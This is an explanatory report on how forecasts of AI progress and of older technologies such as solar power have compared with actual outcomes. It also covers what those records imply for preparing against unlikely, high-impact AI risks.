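# Underestimating advanced AI: what past forecasts show and how to prepare for unlikely outcomes

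## What underestimating AI means and why preparation depends on forecasts

Advanced AI loosely means artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when such systems will arrive, what they will be able to do and how they will change the world. People underestimate AI when they expect it to arrive later, do less or change the world less than it does. This has been the usual mistake recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of events and concluded that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress.

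Preparation depends on forecasts because protection takes time to build. A ministry that wants its hospitals to withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks must find the money, hire people, replace old software and test the result before the attacks come. Any decision about whether and when to start relies on a forecast, even a decision to do nothing, which makes sense only if the danger is remote or small, or if there will still be time to respond once it appears.

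That decision may fall to an official who sets rules and budgets, a company board, or an auditor who judges whether somebody else's plans are good enough. All of them follow the same steps in the same order. They read the record of past forecasts, correct a new forecast for known errors, and work out the consequences of a late forecast. Then they assign a probability to an unlikely disaster, weigh that disaster against likelier outcomes, and choose what to do now and what to hold until a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that sets off an agreed measure.

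### Arrival, strength and effect

A forecaster can be wrong about a capability's arrival, strength, or effect. Arrival is the date on which an AI system first has the capability. Strength is how hard a task the system can do and how often it succeeds. Effect is what changes in the world as a result.

Careful surveys ask separately about when advanced AI will arrive, how capable it will be and how much effect it will have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions). Respondents estimated the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, with AGI defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional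 on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. They also estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026. Finally, they placed the AI of 2040 on a scale of technologies that has credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined.

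Forecasts of when AI will gain an ability and how much effect it will have can err in opposite directions. Suppose an insurer's planners forecast in 2022 that AI would be able to settle a routine claim unaided in 2028, and that a year later the company would need half as many claims staff. The ability arrives in 2025, but a year later the staff has shrunk by only 5%, because the law requires a person to sign every refusal and half the files are still on paper. The planners' date was three years too late, and their predicted staff cut was ten times too large. If they learned only that AI comes sooner than expected, they would move the redundancies forward by three years, which would make their larger mistake, the one about staffing, worse.

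Todd's own forecasts may also have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated revenue. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

An AI can also have large effects without being very capable. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a computer network only once in twenty attempts. That success rate would be too low for most jobs, but an attacker who can easily try a hundred networks will almost certainly get into at least one if the attempts are independent, because the chance that all hundred fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Whether weak or unreliable AI is harmless depends on who is using it and what they lose when it fails.

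### Benchmarks and time horizons

People usually measure the strength of AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score the systems. One example is the set of 228 software tasks described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Once the best systems solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, it no longer separates a strong system from a much stronger one.

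From such a set METR derives a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable timings. The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve running from certain success to certain failure) to the results, which one can write as

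p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h divided by 4^(1/b). With b = 1 that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a flatter curve it is less. Two people can therefore quote very different horizons for one system and both be right, and anyone reading such a number should first look for the success rate.

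The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though readers often take it for the length of time an AI system can work by itself. On tasks they complete, the systems are typically several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

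As long as AI time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster who underestimates how capable AI will be also expects it to reach a given capability too late. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon forecast that is too low by a factor of four is two doublings, or about seven months, behind. This estimate of the delay is rough, because equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

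### Medians, intervals and calibration

A median forecast is the value or date that the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050. A planner whose protection is ready exactly on the median date has an even chance of being late, by the forecaster's estimate.

The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. (Strictly, the question was whether most of the panel would agree that it had arrived.) Multiplying that 80% by the 50% implied by the median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date with an even chance is some years later, probably in the second half of the 2050s.

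A prediction interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses a January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40, so the 60% prediction interval was about 15 to 40 hours. Both ends differ from the median by about the same ratio, which is natural for a quantity that grows by doubling. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

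Measurements also have ranges, which are easy to confuse with prediction intervals. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the model from which Cotra's forecast started, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval reflects uncertainty in measuring an existing model rather than in predicting a future one. It spans more than a factor of four, partly because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

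Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ninety of them occur. One surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Ten surprises in AI are weaker evidence than they seem if all ten forecasts depended on the same guess about the pace of progress, because the forecasts would then tend to be right or wrong together.

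### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest AI models now do well-defined work at a level few forecasters expected. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November METR published harder tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks in these tests that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR had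 models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Large effects on national output and employment have yet to appear.

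### Preparing too late, and preparing for nothing

Lead time is the time from the decision to prepare until the protection works. A water company that decides in January 2027 to replace its control software and finishes in June 2028 has a lead time of seventeen months. Warning time is the time from a recognised sign of danger to the danger itself. People who worry about preparing too late think that with AI, lead time will often be longer than warning time. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, makes this point in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), where he calls the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

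AI progress may be speeding up because AI companies now use AI to build AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the evidence. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, compared with 23% in March, though its staff had also changed what they delegated. METR found that the scores of models from Anthropic, another leading AI company, were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if METR is right, a plan based on the older trend assumes more time to prepare than there will be.

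The opposite worry is a false alarm, a warning that leads people to spend money or restrict something useful to prepare for a danger that never comes. The harm goes beyond the wasted money. Patients may go without a diagnostic tool that regulators held back. A rule written before anyone knows what works may stay in force long after people can see that it doesn't. Officials who have raised one false alarm will also find it harder to get people to listen to their next warning, which may be correct.

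Evidence also supports this worry. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's data showed and 41 times what Google's showed. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were above 100. Critics have replied that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible. This is a reasonable objection at an 80% threshold, because no system can reach 80% if more than one task in five is impossible. But METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It compares the human times in its tests to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, who lacks an experienced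 employee's background knowledge.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace, while Naam finds it far too fast. Much of their disagreement arises because Todd mostly measures benchmarks and revenue, while Naam measures the messy work that employees actually delegate to AI. Which measure is more useful for preparation depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, and AI has improved fastest at tasks of that kind, so benchmark trends are probably a fair guide to it. Replacing a department of experienced staff depends far more on judgment and background knowledge, so Naam's figures deserve more weight there.

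The two worries conflict most over low-probability, high-impact risks, which are outcomes thought unlikely that would do far more harm than the likely ones. An example would be a 5% chance that an AI-assisted attack cuts off a country's electricity for a month within the next ten years. If that estimate is right, there is a 95% chance that no such attack happens in that time. The people who paid for spare transformers and backup controls would then look as though they had wasted the money, even if buying them was the right decision.

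## The record of past technology forecasts, from famous mistakes to statistical studies

Forecasts about older technologies are easier to judge than forecasts about AI because most of the outcomes are known. People who argue that experts underestimate new technology usually start with a few famous cases from engineering and physics in which experts dismissed a technology. These stories are true, but the short versions leave out a lot.

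### Famous underestimates

Simon Newcomb was one of the most eminent American astronomers of his day. In "Is the Airship Coming?", a 1901 article in *McClure's Magazine*, he argued that a machine able to carry even one man through the air at will would need some new metal or some new force. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so a machine big enough for a person would have much less wing area for its weight than a bird. Newcomb was still pessimistic in October 1903, although he allowed that the twentieth century might discover forces that would carry people between continents. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew a machine made of wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine. The scaling argument is correct, but it proves only that flying machines of a given design have a maximum size,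 which Newcomb underestimated.

Wilbur Wright had been no more hopeful. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers had just finished a discouraging season in which their glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Two years later they were flying. Wilbur probably knew as much about flight in 1901 as anyone alive, but much of his knowledge was about what didn't work.

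On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, was irritated by it. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up a nucleus that releases two more neutrons, and each of those can break up another nucleus. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reaction in December 1942. Rutherford's remark was narrower than it sounds, because he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they got back, a method that has never powered a power station. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford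 took the possibility of atomic power seriously in private, and advised a senior British official, Maurice Hankey, to keep an eye on it.

The science writer and novelist Arthur C. Clarke used cases like these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) to distinguish two kinds of mistake. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have the facts they need but refuse to accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for an essential fact that is still undiscovered. Newcomb's mistake was a failure of nerve, since materials and engines good enough for flight existed or were within easy reach. Rutherford's was a failure of imagination, because nobody in 1933 knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered this in December 1938.

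Clarke's distinction is useful for reviewing other people's forecasts. A reviewer can catch a failure of nerve by checking the forecast against facts the forecaster already accepts. If a planner agrees that AI time horizons have been doubling every few months and gives no reason to expect a slowdown, but still budgets for AI that works as it does today, the reviewer can point out the inconsistency. Checking won't reveal facts that nobody has discovered yet, so the only defence against a failure of imagination is to leave some probability for surprises, with a wider prediction interval than the known facts alone seem to justify.

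### Famous overestimates

There are just as many examples of forecasts that overestimated technology, and some of the best come from AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

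Cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, is a more recent case. Since about 2010, people had been predicting that it was a few years away. Neil Dullaghan of the research organisation Rethink Priorities gathered 273 public predictions about it, most of them from the companies trying to make it. By late 2021, the dates for 84 of them had passed, and 75 of those 84 were wrong.

These companies needed investors, which is a reason to discount their dates. But discounting every forecast from people with something to sell would be a poor rule. The heads of AI companies have the same incentive, and they were the only group in Todd's comparison that had not underestimated AI.

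### What such lists can prove

Collections of famous forecasting mistakes don't show how often experts are wrong, because they leave out correct forecasts, such as physicists' statements that perpetual motion machines would not work. Suppose that over a century a thousand eminent scientists each declare one thing impossible, and twenty of them are wrong. An author could fill a chapter with those twenty mistakes, even though the scientists were right 98% of the time. If five hundred had been wrong, the author could have picked the twenty most striking mistakes and written much the same chapter.

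The collections also favour forecasts that make good stories. A famous person's flat denial that something could happen, disproved within weeks, makes a better story than a forecast that came true nine years late. Optimistic forecasts often fail without anyone noticing that the date has passed. In 1985, for example, no headline announced that machines still could not do every kind of work a man can do. People remember Wilbur Wright's gloomy remark only because he went on to fly. Other inventors in 1901 presumably said similar things about their own machines and were right.

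Lists of failed forecasts, whether too pessimistic or too optimistic, can't show how often experts underestimate or overestimate technology. But a single case can refute a rule. If an official argues that a danger needs no preparation because the leading expert in the field rules it out, Rutherford's mistake about atomic energy is enough to refute that argument, regardless of what other experts said.

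### Studies that score every forecast

A researcher who wants to know how often forecasts fail, and in which direction, has to choose forecasts without regard to how they turned out and score all of them, which few people have done.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge the list. The panel found fewer than half of the forecasts right overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright thought the computing forecasts did better because costs had been falling and capability rising at a fast but steady rate, so Kahn and Wiener only had to assume that this would continue.

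Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found something similar in 1990s forecasts by various writers about military technology in 2020. They rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall, and those about gathering and processing information did much better than those about weapons and other physical equipment. Both studies relied on experts who already knew the outcomes and had to decide whether a loosely worded forecast counted as right, so the absolute scores are probably too high. Lenient scoring is a weaker explanation for the gap between information technology and the rest, unless the judges were more lenient with forecasts about information technology.

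A group that included Carie Mullins tried to make scoring less subjective by using a fixed rule. In its first large study, the group scored about 300 technology forecasts (Fye et al., 2013). It found that 38% of forecasts for the next five years were right, compared with 39% for six to ten years ahead and 14% for more than ten years ahead.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had to place long-term bets of its own, then funded a follow-up study of long-range forecasts only. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents on technology, population, energy, the economy, natural resources and the environment. Mullins's team could determine the outcomes of 435. A forecast with a single date counted as a hit if the event came within 30% of the forecast span on either side of that date. For example,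 a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1994 and 2006.

By that rule, about 35% of the 435 forecasts were hits. Among the methods with a reasonable sample, extending a numerical trend did best, at 48% (38 of 80), while expert opinion did badly, at 16% (10 of 61). Mullins estimated that picking dates at random would have scored 21%. She concluded that every method beats a random guess, but for the experts her test shows only that chance could explain why they scored below 21%.

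The comparison between trends and experts is also weak because the two sets of forecasts came from different documents about different subjects. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and population is relatively easy to forecast because most of the people concerned are already alive. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Mullins's 48% and 16% are therefore better evidence about three trend-based documents and one unlucky survey than about trends and experts in general.

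Mullins also found that accuracy hardly changed with the length of the forecast, which seems to contradict the steep drop in the earlier study. The 30% rule partly explains this. It allows a ten-year forecast three years of error on either side and a thirty-year forecast nine, so a random guess about the distant future is also more likely to succeed. Mullins's appendix gives the chance of a lucky guess for each span, and comparing those chances with the hit rates changes how accuracy appears to vary with forecast length.

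| Years ahead | Verified forecasts | Hits | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 | 128 | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 | 260 | 36% | 23% to 38% |

Ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did only slightly better than guessing on average, and some of the longest may have done no better. This comparison is more useful to planners than one that allows larger errors in longer forecasts, because a nine-year error matters just as much when the forecast was made thirty years earlier.

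Another discrepancy is harder to resolve. The technology forecasts in Mullins's set, all for ten years or more, scored 37%, while forecasts beyond ten years in the earlier study scored 14%. The same group did both studies with much the same method. If choosing different documents can change the result that much, neither figure is a very reliable estimate of how often long-range technology forecasts come true.

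Mullins concluded that forecasters were about as likely to put an event too late as too early. Her averages imply that the 236 forecast events that happened came, on average, about one year before the forecast date. Events forecast by experts came about six years early, while those forecast from numerical trends came about seven months late. The expert result is weak evidence that experts are too conservative, because it rests on 19 events and the RAND experts were sometimes vague enough to forecast things that already existed. For example, they expected general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, but vaccines against particular diseases had been in use since the early 1900s.

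The 236 events also leave out forecasts that never came true, because an event that hasn't happened has no date to compare. Some of those forecasts were growth rates or population figures that came out differently. Others were inventions that never arrived, and because these are excluded, Mullins's balance between early and late errors, if anything, understates how over-optimistic the forecasters were.

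Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, explains his doubts about it and about such studies in general in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. His main complaint is that old forecasts are poor evidence. One of the 1964 forecasts was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be scored without deciding what "reliable" means. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so readers can't tell a confident mistake from a long shot or measure calibration. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody planned to check their predictions.

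Muehlhauser also found that Mullins scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, though many were not. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the forecast was scored as a miss because the share had passed 55% in 1985. Another forecast, that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, predicted no event that could be dated, yet such forecasts often received an error of zero years. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, and Muehlhauser found that the Albright, Fye, and Kott and Perconti studies had many of the same limitations.

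That seems right about the percentages. The finding that forecasts err in both directions is more reliable, because only an unusual set of scoring mistakes could hide a large, general bias towards caution. Albright's work also shows the advantage of steady trends, as does Mullins's, with the reservations above. A firmer test of that advantage would need forecasts of something that people measure every year.

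### Energy costs

Energy analysts have published thousands of forecasts of the price of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which can be compared with actual prices a few years later. This is the clearest measured case of experts underestimating a technology.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) examines 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installed solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which are large computer models of the economy, energy and climate that governments use in setting climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

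A system that cost $100 in 2010 would cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected decline of 2.6% a year, but only $20 at the actual 15%. The average projection therefore gave a price nearly four times the real one, and even the most optimistic of the 2,905 gave a price more than two and a half times too high. Bad luck isn't a sensible explanation for so many projections all being too high, though they weren't independent, since modellers share data and assumptions.

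The models went wrong partly because of assumptions the modellers built into them. Many capped how fast solar power could spread. Many also set a floor cost, a level below which a technology's price could never fall, and actual prices repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues knew of no good evidence for such floors. Setting a floor cost is a failure of nerve in Clarke's sense, because the modellers had the record of falling prices and still assumed the fall would stop.

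Forecasts of solar installation were also too low. According to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, the International Energy Agency, whose projections many other modellers use, expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010. It grew by 38% a year on average. Over ten years, growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25, while half that rate multiplies it by about 6. Even the most optimistic scenarios, published by the campaign group Greenpeace from 2007 to 2010, were too low. Greenpeace had good reason to promote solar power, so a dislike of renewable energy can't be the whole explanation.

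Experts who gave their own judgment did slightly better than the models. *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (Curtright, Morgan and Keith, 2008) reports a 2007 survey of 18 specialists from universities, companies and national laboratories on the future price of solar modules, the panels without the wiring and installation. Modules then cost about $3.50 to $4.50 per watt of peak output. The researchers first asked about $0.30, roughly the price at which they thought solar could compete in supplying bulk electricity. Early respondents called this "way too low", so the researchers added a target of $1.20. All 18 specialists gave at least a 70% chance of reaching $1.20 by 2030, but only seven gave better than even odds of reaching $0.30.

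By 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about $0.10 a watt. Gregory Nemet, who studies the history of the industry, wrote in Econbrowser's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* that prices in 2019 were already lower than the most optimistic experts had expected for 2030. His claim is a little unfair to the 2007 group, since a few of them named $0.10 or $0.20 as the lowest price they could imagine. But those who assessed crystalline silicon, the kind of panel that came to dominate the market, gave best estimates for 2030 between $0.60 and $2.00. Curtright and colleagues thought that getting below $1 would probably take a new class of device. They concluded that solar power might struggle to compete for large-scale electricity over the next 40 years, so they advised governments to be cautious about large subsidies for the panels of the day.

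*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) directly compares experts with simple trend formulas. It covers six technologies, listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water). For each technology, the study collected forecasts that experts had made in earlier years and generated others from formulas, using only the data available at the time. Some formulas assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, others that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The study then compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

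All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. In five of the six, the median forecasts were higher than the real cost. The formulas came closer than the experts overall, and their 90% prediction intervals (from the 5th percentile to the 95th) were much more likely to contain the real cost than the experts' intervals, which often missed it. The experts expected too little progress and were too sure of their forecasts. That combination is bad for planning, because a narrow interval makes a contingency plan seem unnecessary.

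The formulas' failure is more surprising than the experts'. The formulas assumed no minimum cost and included no judgement about what was realistic, yet they still underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues attribute this to change across the whole energy sector, as governments and markets turned towards clean technology in ways that the older data did not yet show. Progress can therefore be faster than past trends suggest. How far this result applies to other fields is uncertain. The longest forecasts covered ten years, and the same policies advanced several of the technologies together, so the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests. Meng and colleagues make much the same point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, and add that nobody knows whether costs will keep falling faster than forecast.

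Clean energy costs have so far continued to fall faster than forecast. In *Are we too pessimistic?*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues found that cost projections for solar power, wind power and batteries were still too high. Their review covered 150 long-term scenarios from 40 studies, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). Lithium-ion storage fell from $450 per kilowatt-hour to about $175 by 2020, while the most optimistic projections for that year were around $250. Most forecasts for 2050 lie between $60 and $360, but pv magazine reports that companies have recently bid $60 or less for near-term projects. Quartz reports that the researcher Ajay Gambhir found offshore wind costs had fallen much faster than any of a set of 2014 forecasts had predicted.

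So forecasters had the evidence of their own earlier mistakes and made the same one again. They probably understood the technology well enough but went wrong when they had to turn that understanding into a number for a distant year. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for estimating costs without asking experts for a price. Researchers ask them how complex the design is and how much of it engineers must adapt to each site, then look up how costs fell for technologies with similar answers. When researchers tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

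### Where forecasts run slow

Way and colleagues point out that costs after inflation stay roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, so the example of solar power is not a reason to expect more of every new technology. Nuclear power spread in the 1970s about as fast as solar power has recently, then levelled off, and its costs have stayed flat or risen. Engineers have worked for 50 years on capturing carbon dioxide from power stations without any promising fall in cost. A forecaster who expected either technology to follow solar power's path would have been wrong by more than the solar forecasters were.

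Solar panels and batteries had a long record of costs falling by a fairly steady percentage each year, while nuclear power and cultured meat did not. Across thousands of projections, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on trends this steady, usually because they expected the trend to slow soon. Nobody has shown that forecasts are generally too cautious elsewhere. Mullins's forecasts erred in both directions, and the promises about cultured meat erred almost entirely on the optimistic side.

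Selection is a problem with the solar studies too. Researchers have studied solar forecasts so closely because solar power surprised people, and a technology whose steady trend had broken in 2010 would have attracted fewer papers. The best reply is that some researchers have tested trends on broad collections of technologies without selecting the successful ones. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used 62 technologies, and *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) used 53. The 2015 paper also measured how large forecast errors tend to be, by forecasting from past dates using only earlier data. Way and colleagues report that, over roughly 6,000 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead, the errors were close to what the method predicts, and that trends rarely break once a technology has an established rate of improvement.

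Anyone who must prepare for AI can therefore ask whether the quantity in each forecast has followed a steady trend. AI time horizons have grown by a fairly steady multiple for years, much as the price of solar panels has fallen, so a forecast that they will level off next year deserves suspicion if it gives no reason. There is no such trend for the number of claims staff an insurer will need in 2030 or the date of the first AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and the record of past forecasts gives no grounds for moving these forecasts earlier rather than later.

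It is easier to tell a steady trend from a broken one in hindsight. In 2007 the decline in solar power prices looked like a broken trend. Manufacturers had expanded capacity nearly tenfold over the previous decade, but prices had not fallen as expected. Curtright and colleagues noted that a silicon shortage might explain this, or that the industry might be maturing and improving more slowly. The shortage was the better explanation, but the evidence available then didn't settle the question. A forecaster who ignored the pause and assumed the long-run fall of about 10% a year would have predicted a price between $0.31 and $0.40 by 2030. The experts thought that was optimistic, but the actual price reached that range more than ten years early.

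## How forecasts of AI progress have scored against outcomes

Forecasts of AI progress have a shorter history than forecasts of energy costs, but they are often easier to score, because a benchmark result on a fixed date is hard to dispute and organisers now usually ask for probabilities or intervals as well as a best guess. Forecasters have mostly underestimated test scores, especially in mathematics, and AI companies' revenue. They have overestimated the pace of change in computing hardware, public concern and one well-known programming benchmark. So far they have been right to expect little change in the wider economy.

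### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, surveyed leading AI scientists, 352 of whom responded. She asked about 32 milestones, including folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. For each milestone, the scientists estimated the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it.

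In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found them about right. He counted six milestones that the scientists had predicted too early and six too late. They had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at Angry Birds by 2023, and it hadn't.

Alexander wrote in 2023, too early to test the 2016 survey's most distant dates. The scientists surveyed had expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066. By 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so that date was about forty years too late. The scientists forecast the nearer milestones well but underestimated progress in mathematical reasoning.

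The answers also depended on the wording. Grace asked some scientists when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation, the median was 2138. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so at least one of those medians can't have reflected a considered opinion.

In summer 2022 Grace put the same questions to about 740 scientists, and the results were much worse. About a year later, Alexander counted nine milestones that had come earlier than the median date and none that had come on time or late. That count alone is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because every median date was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. But the scientists had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If their forecasts were well calibrated,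 only about three of the 32 milestones would come that early, spread over many years.

AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when Grace sent out the questions. An AI system beat top professional poker players in 2019, but the scientists surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Perhaps they assumed they had misunderstood the question because AI had so clearly done this already. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which they had placed between four and ten years away.

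The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although the solution still lacked formal validation in October. If the solution holds, AI did in less than two years what the researchers expected to take about thirty.

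Todd did little better, giving such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticising claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Contests and tournaments, 2019 to 2022

Survey respondents have little incentive to answer carefully, so people competing for prizes might forecast better. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Mullins's study, commissioned a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities and build a record of accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) compared those answers with the site's combined forecasts.

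To test for bias, the analyst found the percentile of each forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasters are unbiased, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. They did across all 69 questions together, but not within every subject. Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores, and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that difference.

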